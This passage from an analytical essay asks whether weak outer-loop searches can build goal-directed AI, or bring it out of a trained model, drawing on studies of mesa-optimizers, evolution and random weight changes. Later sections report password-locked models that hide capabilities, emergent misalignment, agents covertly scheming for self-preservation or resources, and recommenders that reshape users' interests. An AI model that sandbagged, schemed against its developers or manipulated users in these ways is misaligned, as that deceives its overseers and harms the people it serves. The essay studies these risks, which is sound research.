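where U(d) is the expected value of the action and β is how reliably the mouse picks the better one. Of all the ways to behave that achieve a given average value, this is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible about the mouse. Setting β to ln 2 gives the observed 80%. The goal-directedness is then the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's moves, minus the same average for a coin toss:

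0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 = 0.28 bits

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and so would a mouse that always avoided it. A mouse that moved at random would score zero. Multiplying the values by ten doesn't change the score, because a smaller β compensates. The measure therefore avoids the scale problem that affected earlier attempts to include utility in a measure of optimization.

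The result depends heavily on the choice of goal. Anything that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score if the supposed goal is to do exactly what it does, so the goal has to concern something the actions affect, such as who gets the cheese. Reaching an easy goal is also weaker evidence of goal-directedness. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the measure fell for agents that reached it perfectly, because more behaviors would have reached it by chance.

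A thermostat, a lookup table and a short planner show how the two definitions differ. The planner needs only ten lines of Python:

```
def plan(state, depth):
    if depth == 0:
        return score(state), None
    best_value, best_action = float("-inf"), None
    for action in actions(state):
        next_state = predict(state, action)
        value, _ = plan(next_state, depth - 1)
        if value > best_value:
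            best_value, best_action = value, action
    return best_value, best_action
```

For each available action, the program predicts the next state and works out the best result it could reach from there in the remaining steps. It then returns the action that leads to the best result. Three other functions list the available actions, predict their effects and score the outcomes. The program is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

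A thermostat that turns a heater on when a room is cold and off when it is warm isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search. But the goal of a comfortable room predicts everything it does, so its behaviour scores the maximum of 1 bit per decision. A lookup table that stores the best route through each of 1,000 mazes doesn't search either, and Hubinger and colleagues explicitly rule out such tables as optimizers. On those mazes, the table may behave exactly like a planner.

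The differences appear when circumstances change. If somebody replaces the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat will keep cooling a cold room. The table has no route for a new maze. The planner can cope with both changes as long as its predictions are right. Only the planner has goal-directed structure as defined so far, meaning machinery that selects actions by their predicted effects and adapts to change. High goal-directedness on familiar tasks therefore can't show that an outer loop has built such structure. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing a system's situation might help distinguish its true goals from those that merely fit its past behaviour.

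### The weakness argument

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) doubts that an automated search will design an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose workings its programmers don't understand. In the scenario most like human evolution, each candidate has to learn about the world from scratch before anyone can judge it, which would probably take weeks or months. An outer loop this slow would supply "only dozens of bits of information", enough to tune a human-designed learning algorithm but probably not to invent a new one.

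A search with one run per month and a yes-or-no decision after each would supply at most 120 bits in ten years. Training 1,000 candidates each month and keeping the best would raise the limit to about 1,200 bits but take 120,000 runs.

One reader replied with examples of searches that found learning algorithms, including one by Co-Reyes and colleagues that rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Byrnes answered that this search chose only a loss function, which contained at most 104 bits of information. To use it, a programmer would still have to write perhaps thousands of lines of code based on what people already knew about reinforcement learning. The researchers had also made sure their search space included existing algorithms.

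A general version of the argument has four premises:

- Goal-directed structure takes many bits to specify.
- An outer loop can't write more information into a system than its evaluations return.
- Typical evaluation budgets return far fewer bits than the structure needs.
- Nothing else in the loop supplies the rest.

The limit on what a loop can write is sound because it follows from counting the possible results, but it doesn't restrict how complicated the product can be. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave an example in a comment on *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. A program grows mostly through random changes and mechanical copying, while somebody chooses just K of its bits. Nearly every bit of the finished program might still turn out to have a function, because the chosen bits work together with the random ones. Similarly, MeZO changed all 66 billion weights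 of a model using at most 320,000 bits from the training data. An agent can therefore be long and hard to understand even if a search supplied few of its bits. The other three premises depend on what the loop is trying to build and what it starts with.

### How short a planner can be

The ten-line planner is roughly 100 tokens long. At about 3 bits per token, it takes about 300 bits to specify, which is less than the maximum of 660 bits that 80 harness scores could supply.

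A planner can even be the shortest solution to a task. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long maze. If the route passes 1,000 junctions with two exits each, writing down every turn takes 1,000 bits. The ten-line planner would never finish, because the possible routes double at every junction. A version that records which junctions it has visited is only slightly longer, and it quickly solves this maze and others. An outer loop that favours short programs might therefore find a planner even if it tests candidates on only one maze.

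Having many different tasks also favours planners. In a simple model by Hubinger and colleagues, an outer process has P bits of optimization to divide among N tasks, each of which needs a completely different solution. If it tunes the system directly for every task, each gets P/N bits. If it instead spends f bits on building a planner, which then contributes x bits of its own to each task, the total per task is

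(P − f)/N + x

This is more than P/N when N is greater than f/x. A planner that compares 1,000 plans and picks the best contributes about 10 bits per task. If building it takes 300 bits, it is worth having when there are more than 30 tasks.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that restricting each system to a narrow task, as in Drexler's services, would make mesa-optimizers less likely. An outer loop that tunes all the services together might undo this benefit, because a single search would then cover many different tasks.

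The model requires P to be at least as large as f. A weak loop, such as a single choice among 80 finished harnesses, supplies only 6.3 bits, so it can select a 300-bit planner only if the proposer can already write most of it.

A planner is also harder to find than its length suggests. Most searches improve a candidate step by step, so they need a series of intermediate versions that each perform reasonably well, but much of a planner may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. For example, without the line that compares values, the ten-line planner returns the last action on the list.

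The other problem is that the planner needs a function that predicts the effects of actions. For chess, this function needs only the rules of the game. To predict how a company's customers would respond, it would need a detailed model of how people behave, which would take far more than 300 bits. The planner is short only because it leaves this knowledge out. A harness search has an advantage here because the trained model inside the harness can make the predictions.

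### An optimizer evolved from simple operations

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) measured how hard it is to find a learning algorithm by trial and error. Each candidate program had one part that set up the memory, one that made predictions, and one that changed the memory after seeing the correct answer. The programs were built from 65 operations of the kind students learn by high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. These did not include derivatives, so any use of gradients had to evolve.

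The search kept a population of programs. In each cycle, it picked a few at random (usually ten), copied the best of them, changed the copy at random and discarded the oldest program in the population.

Real and colleagues allowed only the necessary operations and fixed the length of each part of the program, yet only one random program in 10⁷ beat a standard method at fitting a straight-line relationship, which corresponds to about 23 bits of selection. On other simple tasks, as few as one in 10¹² succeeded, or 40 bits. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the straight-line task, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder.

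Real and colleagues then generated data with small neural networks. Random search no longer found a solution, but evolution did, and its solution depended on the number of tasks. With one task, the best program copied the network's weights as fixed numbers. With as many as 100 tasks, each with different weights, evolution produced a program that learned the weights by gradient descent. This fits the model by Hubinger and colleagues, in which a general method is worthwhile only when there are many tasks.

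Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers, because they search for weights that score well. By that definition, the outer loop built an optimizer that uses gradients without computing any itself. The evolved program has only 14 instructions. If choosing each operation and its inputs takes about 10 bits, the whole program takes about 140 bits, so at least some optimizers don't take many bits to specify.

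But this optimizer adjusts its predictions to fit the data. It doesn't choose actions by their effects, so it isn't goal-directed in the sense that matters here. The researchers also supplied part of the optimizer themselves, since their code ran the learning step on each example in turn. The evolved programs had no loops or function calls, so they could not have expressed the ten-line planner as written.

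A larger experiment started from empty programs and allowed up to 58 operations in each part. Searches ran on 10,000 processor cores, typically for five days. Each core could process 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second, partly because the search detected duplicates and stopped poor programs early, so a five-day run would process 9 to 43 trillion programs. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer neural network on tasks not used in the search. After further tuning, the best program classified 84.1% of images correctly when choosing between two categories, compared with 82.2% for the hand-designed network. It used several known techniques, such as normalizing gradients and combining the weights from successive training steps.

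A search of this size tests at least 100 billion times as many candidates as the running example. It is feasible only because each test runs a tiny program on a tiny task. Testing one harness takes 300 answers from a language model, so a harness search could never test enough candidates to make up for a proposer that knew nothing about programming.

### Evolution as a counterexample

Natural selection computes no gradients, yet it produced brains that can plan. Yudkowsky estimated that it works very slowly. Mammals typically undergo about 1 bit of selection per generation, and in his account that bit is spread across the whole gene pool. Selection also has to remove the harmful mutations that copying errors keep adding. Yudkowsky calculated that selection could maintain at most 100 million meaningful DNA bases (25 megabytes) against these errors.

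Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check the argument, but it did not give the expected result. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote it and found that the amount of information that selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which might allow the entire human genome to be meaningful. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but kept the estimate of roughly 1 bit per generation. Readers also disputed what the bit applied to, and one suggested counting 1 bit for each group of genes that organisms inherit together, which would give a much higher total.

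Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They measure the information that selection has put into a population by the KL divergence between how the population evolves with selection and how it would evolve without it. In each generation, this can grow by at most

k × N × C

where N is the size of the population, C is the strength of selection in bits, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. If half the population reproduces equally and the other half not at all, C is 1 bit. That corresponds to Yudkowsky's figure, but the new limit is at least N times higher.

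The factor of N arises because each of the N offspring has its parent chosen separately. A population can approach the limit only when selection on each gene is weak. If selection is so strong that a gene carried by one individual spreads to everybody in a single generation, log₂ N bits of selection add only log₂ N bits of information. When selection gives the gene only a slight advantage, the information gained can approach N times the bits of selection used. Each gene then gains very little, but many genes can improve at once.

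Hledík and colleagues give the example of a sexually reproducing population of 10,000 with a C of only 0.03 bits. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, or 600 million bits over a million generations, which is a tenth of the most the human genome could hold. They doubt that evolution accumulated this much, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

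In a genetic algorithm, N is the number of candidates scored in each round. If half of 80 harnesses survive and each survivor leaves two copies, the limit is 80 bits, compared with 6.3 bits for picking a single winner. But the 80 bits are spread across the population, so any one harness may contain far fewer. A loop would have to combine parts from different harnesses over many rounds to gather much of this information in one harness.

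Evolution shows that selection by score can build goal-directed structure if it runs long enough. It doesn't show that a loop with a few dozen candidates could do the same, because evolution had enormous populations and hundreds of millions of years.

Evolution also didn't have to write a model of the world into the genome, because it supplied learning machinery that could acquire, through experience, the knowledge needed for planning. Byrnes points out that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the part of the brain that does most of the learning has over 100 trillion connections. Byrnes later acknowledged that the number of connections is only a rough guide to how much a brain stores, but people clearly learn most of what they know during their lives.

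Some researchers expect gradient training to repeat this pattern by producing an inner process that improves much faster than the training itself. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution and gradient training are too different for this comparison. The animals in one generation together go through many billions of learning steps. Most of what they learn is lost when they die, although some species teach their young, and selection changes the next generation only slightly. Gradient training has no such gap between what is learned and what is passed on, because every step changes the weights that the model goes on using.

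In this respect, an outer loop that uses only scores resembles evolution more than gradient training does. A harness may learn something useful while answering 300 questions, but the loop keeps only its total score. The loop may therefore favour harnesses that can learn during a test, as evolution favoured animals that could learn during their lives. Loops that pass on more than a score, such as GEPA, which also passes on traces, lose less of what each candidate learns.

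### What the loop doesn't have to build

The claim that nothing else supplies the missing bits is the weakest part of the argument. Co-Reyes and colleagues' search depended on human-written code, and evolution depended on what animals learned from their surroundings. A harness search starts with a trained language model. Byrnes accepts that outer loops could be important when people have already designed most of the system. He allows that AGI might be only a few such searches away, but doubts it.

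An outer loop can also get more information from each run by using gradients. In 2021, Byrnes knew of no automated search for a learning algorithm that had led to state-of-the-art results. In 2025, Oh and colleagues reported one in *Nature*. Their outer loop discovered a reinforcement learning rule that outperformed hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari video games and did well on benchmarks that the loop had not used. Because the loop adjusted the rule by gradient, its success is only weak evidence about what searches that use only scores can achieve.

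The argument is strongest against the case Byrnes had in mind, where a slow outer loop designs a large, opaque agent from scratch, and much weaker against a short planner in a harness. But a planner written as ordinary code would be easier to find, because people could read the harness the search selected and see that it compares actions by their predicted results.

### Far-sighted behaviour without a planner

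An outer loop can also make a system act as if it cared about the future without building a planning mechanism. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with agents trained to maximize only their immediate reward. In each round, an agent either cooperated or defected. Defecting increased its reward in the current round by 0.5, while cooperating increased its reward in the next round by 1. An agent that always cooperated would average 0 per round, and one that always defected would average −0.5. Because training considered only the current round, it should have taught the agents to defect, and ordinary reinforcement learning almost always did.

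Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents side by side. At regular intervals, it replaced the worst 20% of agents with copies of the best 20%, judging each agent only by its reward in the last round of the interval. It also randomly varied the learning rates. The agents often learned to cooperate when the population was large (the sizes tested were 10, 100 and 1,000) and the intervals were short.

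Selection in each interval was weak. The worst fifth of the agents left no copies and the best fifth left two each, so C was only 0.4 bits by Hledík and colleagues' formula. But the loop repeated this selection many times and copied the agents' weights as well as their learning rates, so the effects could accumulate.

Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. When the loop evaluates agents only every several rounds, an agent that cooperates early can benefit before the loop evaluates it. This doesn't explain why cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single round. The second reason does: an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward tends to be higher. In a separate test without an outer loop, agents trained with a different method, Q-learning, also learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. This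 happened only from a specially chosen starting point, but it shows that an outer loop isn't the only possible cause.

Each agent was a single number that set how often it defected. It couldn't predict or search, so it wasn't an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But an agent that always cooperated would get the maximum score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure if its goal was assumed to be a better next round. The outer loop had changed what the behaviour achieved without building a planner, and the change from defecting to cooperating takes only 1 bit to describe.

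Rotating the agents among several copies of the game largely prevented this, because an agent that cooperated improved the next round for whichever agent took its place and so gained no advantage over the others. Cooperation fell to nearly the level seen without the outer loop, although it still reached up to 20% with ten agents and one-round intervals.

A second experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in that type, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Each recommender learned to predict what users would click. Population-based training, which selected among 20 recommenders for accuracy, made them accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of users change faster and shifted users' interests further. A recommender can become more accurate by learning about its users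 or by making them more predictable, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Krueger and colleagues built these effects on users into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how large they would be on a real platform. The additional shift appeared only among recommenders more than 60% accurate. Even so, an outer loop too weak to build a planner may still favour those of Drexler's services that raise revenue by changing their customers. Rotating the recommenders among simulated audiences, which had worked in the simple game, did not noticeably reduce the shift.

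## Whether weak selection can bring out goal-directed behaviour already in a model

A language model trained on a large share of human writing has seen many examples of people pursuing goals and may already be able to pursue them itself. If so, an outer loop only has to find a prompt, a setting or a small weight change that gets the model to act like a planner, rather than build one. The weakness argument compares a loop's budget with the bits needed to specify goal-directed structure from scratch. But a loop that starts from a trained model only needs enough bits to specify the behaviour given that model, which can be far fewer.

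### Description length given a trained model

The conditional description length of a behaviour is the length of the shortest program that produces it, when the program can use a trained model's weights without counting them. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it for a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ:

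C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T with access to θ

Without the weights, the program would have to contain everything needed for the task. The difference between the program's lengths with and without the weights is the amount of information the model holds about the task.

No procedure is guaranteed to find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for short ones, and the length of each is an upper limit on the length of the shortest. Some of their programs add a prompt, some train the model on a few examples before it answers, and some attach an adapter. They compress the prompts and examples with the model itself, so text to which the model assigns high probability takes few bits.

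Three pretrained models started with scores between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%, and one of about 1.2 million bits raised it only to 78.4%. In the running example, the 24,000 individual results could supply 4,358 bits, but the 80 scores could not. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced the trained weights of the smaller Olmo3-7B with random ones, no program they tried scored above 1.1%.

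Further training shortens the program needed to bring out a model's best performance. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on the math benchmark GSM8K. After post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason, programs longer than about 10,000 bits added almost nothing to the score. Gradient training had already put most of what an outer loop would otherwise have to supply into the weights. Part of the reduction in program length may be specific to GSM8K, because the developers had included its training problems in the post-training data.

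Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to tell eliciting from teaching. They add up the model's loss on each training example just before it trains on that example, then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

excess description length = (sum of first-time losses) − n × (final test loss)

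Suppose a model's loss falls from 5 bits per example to 1. If it falls after a single example, the total loss over ten examples is 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 bits. Ten examples at the final loss would total 10 bits, so the excess is 4 bits. If the loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the total is about 3,000 bits and the excess is about 2,000. The improvement is the same, but in the first case the model probably had the skill already. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of models and finds that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough to bring out a large part of a model's best performance.

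One example can have a large effect because it may settle which of several rules the model already knows applies. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". It can already produce all three, and a single worked answer shows which kind is wanted. The earlier limits on feedback still hold. A yes-or-no result can single out one rule among 1,000 only if the other 999 would have given the opposite result, so this would rarely happen, and the average information is still at most 1 bit.

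### Density decides what a search finds

A search may not find a behaviour even when its description is short. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide capabilities unless given a password. A password of eight random letters takes only 38 bits to write down, but 80 random guesses would have about a 1 in 2.6 billion chance of including it.

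What matters to a search is density, the share of the proposer's candidates that produce the behaviour. If that share is p, the chance that N independent candidates include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If 1 harness in 10,000 produces goal-directed behaviour, 80 tries have a 0.8% chance of including one that does. The chance is 8% if the rate is 1 in 1,000, and 98% if it is 1 in 20. All three cases involve the same 6.3 bits of selection, so the chance of finding the behaviour depends on how common it already is among the harnesses.

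A high density always implies a short description, because a harness can be identified by its place in the proposer's list. That takes about 13 bits at a density of 1 in 10,000 and about 4 bits at 1 in 20. A short description doesn't imply a high density, as the password shows. A better proposer can also change the density without any extra selection, because it brings its own knowledge of how to write agents. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20 saves about 9 bits, more than the roughly 6 bits of selection the loop exerts by choosing among 80 candidates.

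A search can come across the behaviour without selecting it. If 1 harness in 20 has the behaviour and it doesn't affect the score, the winner has it 5% of the time, the same as without selection. If the behaviour instead adds 5 percentage points to the score, equal to the standard deviation among the other harnesses, the best of 80 has it about 30% of the time, assuming scores are normally distributed and free of noise. That percentage would be higher if the metric rewarded the behaviour more strongly.

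A small test can miss a behaviour that is rare among the proposals. If none of 80 harnesses shows the behaviour, up to 3.7% of the proposals could still show it, at 95% confidence. A larger search with the same proposer could easily find it.

### Thirteen numbers and 90,000 rewards

Morris and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers, which total 208 bits. That figure leaves out the code and the fixed random projection, and it is a poor measure of the work of finding the numbers. Training went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so it returned up to 90,000 bits of reward. With success rates between 76% and 91%, the limit would be closer to 40,000 to 70,000 bits. A small outer search also chose the best of seven learning rates, a choice of at most 2.8 bits.

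Their other set-up started at 88.2% and gained only 3.6 points, so format may explain much of the 15-point gain. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already stored the knowledge it needed and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its solutions longer. The gains on harder benchmarks described earlier show that such a change can still help a model solve problems.

Two patterns support the idea that the model already had most of the skill. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of what full training achieved, and Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining, which would make its mathematical ability unusually easy to bring out.

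An ordinary outer loop can usually handle 10 to 20 settings, so it could search over thirteen numbers. Morris and colleagues used gradients, so their experiment doesn't show that a search by score would have found equally good numbers.

### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, came closer to a pure outer loop. They made 5,000 copies of a trained model and added a small random number to every weight in each copy. They then scored each copy on 200 questions and kept the best 50. These 50 copies each answer a new question, and the most common answer becomes the final one. The method computes no gradients, and no copy builds on an earlier one.

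The table compares the result with those of GRPO and PPO, another reinforcement learning method, using the same amount of training computation for each. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The scores are percentages.

| Model and task | Base model | Base model, voting | PPO | GRPO | Best 50 copies, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Countdown | 10.0 | 12.8 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 58.4 |
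| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 79.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| OLMo3-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.8 | 66.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| OLMo3-7B-Instruct, chemistry | 27.2 | 30.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 43.0 |
| OLMo3-7B (not instruction-tuned), programming | 29.1 | 39.1 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 40.5 |

Random changes roughly matched reinforcement learning overall, doing much better on Countdown and much worse on some other tasks. The comparison somewhat favours random changes, because the reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, gave only one answer per question. With 50 votes each, PPO and GRPO both reached about 79% on Countdown with OLMo3-7B-Instruct, which closes much of the gap.

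The search was weak in the amount of information it wrote, since specifying which 50 of the 5,000 copies to keep takes about 400 bits. But finding those copies took a million answers, about 40 times as many as the running example uses.

It worked because good copies were common. Gan and Isola measured the share of random changes that left a model at least as accurate as before. On GSM8K, this share rose from 0% for a Qwen model with half a billion weights to 64% for one with 32 billion. Gan and Isola suggest that such high shares may partly explain why training on random rewards sometimes helps, as it did in the coin-toss experiments by Mao and colleagues, because even a step in an arbitrary direction has a fair chance of improving the model.

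Without pretraining, the method scored close to zero at every size tested. In a small experiment on what pretraining contributes, Gan and Isola trained a network to continue several kinds of curve, including straight lines, sine waves and square waves, and then made 1,000 copies with randomly changed weights. The copies continued a given curve in many different ways, and some fitted a straight line well. Random changes to an untrained network produced no good continuations. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted them almost perfectly, so selection had almost nothing to improve. Random changes were useful when training had taught the network several behaviours and the search only had to pick one.

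Much of the improvement from the search was superficial. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the 50 copies answered 86.7% of the questions correctly. Of the improvement, 19.0 points came from questions that the base model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 from questions it had got wrong. These figures imply that the base model started at about 56%, well below the 79.8% in the table, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how strictly one checks the format. A large part of GRPO's gain also came from format.

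A vote among 50 models requires running all 50, and most outer loops don't produce such a group. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) looked for one good model instead in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* They restricted the search to 64 random directions in the space of weights and used a statistical model of earlier scores to choose each new candidate. With 200 candidates, their search did about as well as picking the best of 1,000 random changes. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, their search averaged 67.8% and the best of 1,000 averaged 66.1%, compared with 61.5% for the base model.

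Better search didn't help when there was nothing better nearby to find. On MATH-500, the guided search raised the 1.5-billion-weight model's score on the selection questions from 58.0% to 63.8%, but its test score fell from 41.0% to 40.4%. The extra selection had favoured candidates that happened to do well on the selection questions.

One of ten guided searches on Countdown chose a model that scored 34.5% on the test, compared with an average of 19.7% across all ten. Cendra and colleagues could not find the region containing that model again, even when they searched the same 64 directions. The better model was close to the original and easy to describe, but rare. If a search has a 10% chance of reaching such a region, a developer who searches once will probably miss it. If 20 developers each search once, there is an 88% chance that at least one will find it.

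### From accuracy to dispositions

All these studies measure accuracy, and none shows a weak search bringing out a goal. Gan and Isola suggest that the neighbourhood of a trained model may contain different personalities as well as different skills, but they tested only a simple case. They randomly changed an image generator and scored each version by how blue or yellow its pictures looked. The highest-scoring versions tended to produce pictures in the chosen colour.

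The best evidence on how small changes affect a model's dispositions comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave more broadly. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give harmful answers to ordinary questions about other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time on questions outside those fields.

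Turner and colleagues found in 2025 that a rank-1 adapter was enough to produce the effect. Such an adapter adds the product of two lists of numbers to a weight matrix. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, that means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. At about 2 bits each, those 10,000 numbers would hold around 20,000 bits. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect by training a single rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice.

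Rao and colleagues also found that the effect was fragile. Training on safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment after only 40 examples and to protect the model against another round of bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. A standard test with harmful requests showed no strong effect, because the misalignment appeared mainly in answers to harmless questions.

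Emergent misalignment shows that a small change can switch on a broad disposition. It doesn't show that a weak outer loop would find that change, because the studies produced it by gradient training on thousands of examples and did not measure how many random changes would have the same effect. The result also may not extend to goal-directed behaviour, since a model can give bad financial advice without planning.

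Prompts are closer to what outer loops vary. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that a prompt alone can make some models broadly misaligned if it presents harmful answers as behaviour to continue rather than as evidence to consult.

In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues studied scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the developers or users want. They placed agents in four realistic settings where scheming could help an agent preserve itself or acquire resources. By default the agents almost never schemed, and the highest rate was 3%, for one model in one setting. Adding prompt passages written to encourage agency and goal-directedness could raise the rate sharply, but passages taken from harnesses in commercial use rarely did.

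The findings of Hopman and colleagues fit the distinction between description length and density. A short passage was enough to specify the behaviour, but few of the passages that developers use did so. A loop that starts from ordinary harnesses would therefore rarely find the behaviour by chance. The density could rise if the metric rewarded persistence and the proposer kept adding instructions to pursue the goal at all costs, but the experiment had no outer loop, so it did not test this.

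Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *SchemeArena* that, of the factors they varied, stating a long-term goal in the prompt most increased scheming by five tool-using agents. Their benchmark kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed, so its rates don't measure how common scheming is in ordinary use. The comparison between prompts with and without a goal is more informative, and suggests a written goal can be enough to direct abilities that a model already has.

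### An agent made from a loop and a goal

A harness can also turn a model that answers single questions into a system that acts repeatedly:

```
def run(goal):
    history = []
    while not finished(history):
        action = model(goal, history)
        result = execute(action)
        history.append((action, result))
    return history
```

The program asks the model for an action, carries it out, adds the result to the record and asks again. It is about 50 tokens long, or roughly 150 bits at 3 bits per token, and a ten-token goal adds about 30 bits. The ten-line planner has a function for predicting what an action will do and a line that compares results, but this program leaves both tasks to the model. If the model can do them, the whole system selects actions by their predicted effects and adapts when something goes wrong; otherwise it repeats its mistakes.

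Many harnesses already contain such a program, so an outer loop often doesn't have to discover one. The loop may need to change only the goal, the tools or the instructions on when to stop.

One can object that none of this is new goal-directed structure. Gradient training built the ability to predict and compare, and an instruction to plan ahead does not itself contain the ability to plan. On this view, the outer loop added only a few bits, and the argument that it is too weak to build goal-directed structure still holds.

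However, the finished system may act the same wherever its parts came from. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness would give the same score to an agent built by a long search and to one that a prompt brought out of a trained model, if the two behaved alike. The people affected by the system would see no difference either. Suppose the company in the earlier example runs all its services on one capable model. A search for higher revenue could then favour a prompt that gets the model to pursue revenue across the services, and selecting that prompt might take only a few bits.

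Both points are correct, but the objection is about which process built the machinery, while the reply is about what the system will do. The reply matters more for predicting behaviour, though where the machinery came from still has practical consequences. If a goal exists only in a prompt, an inspector can read it and remove it by deleting the prompt, but neither is possible for a goal that a search has brought out by changing weights.

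The effect of a weak search also depends on the abilities the model already has. Random changes to an untrained network achieved nothing, and Gan and Isola leave open how far their method could take a model beyond its existing abilities. If a service runs on a small model that can't plan, a weak search has little to bring out. The same 80 candidates can have a much larger effect on a service that runs on a general model, and that effect may grow with each new model even if the search stays the same.
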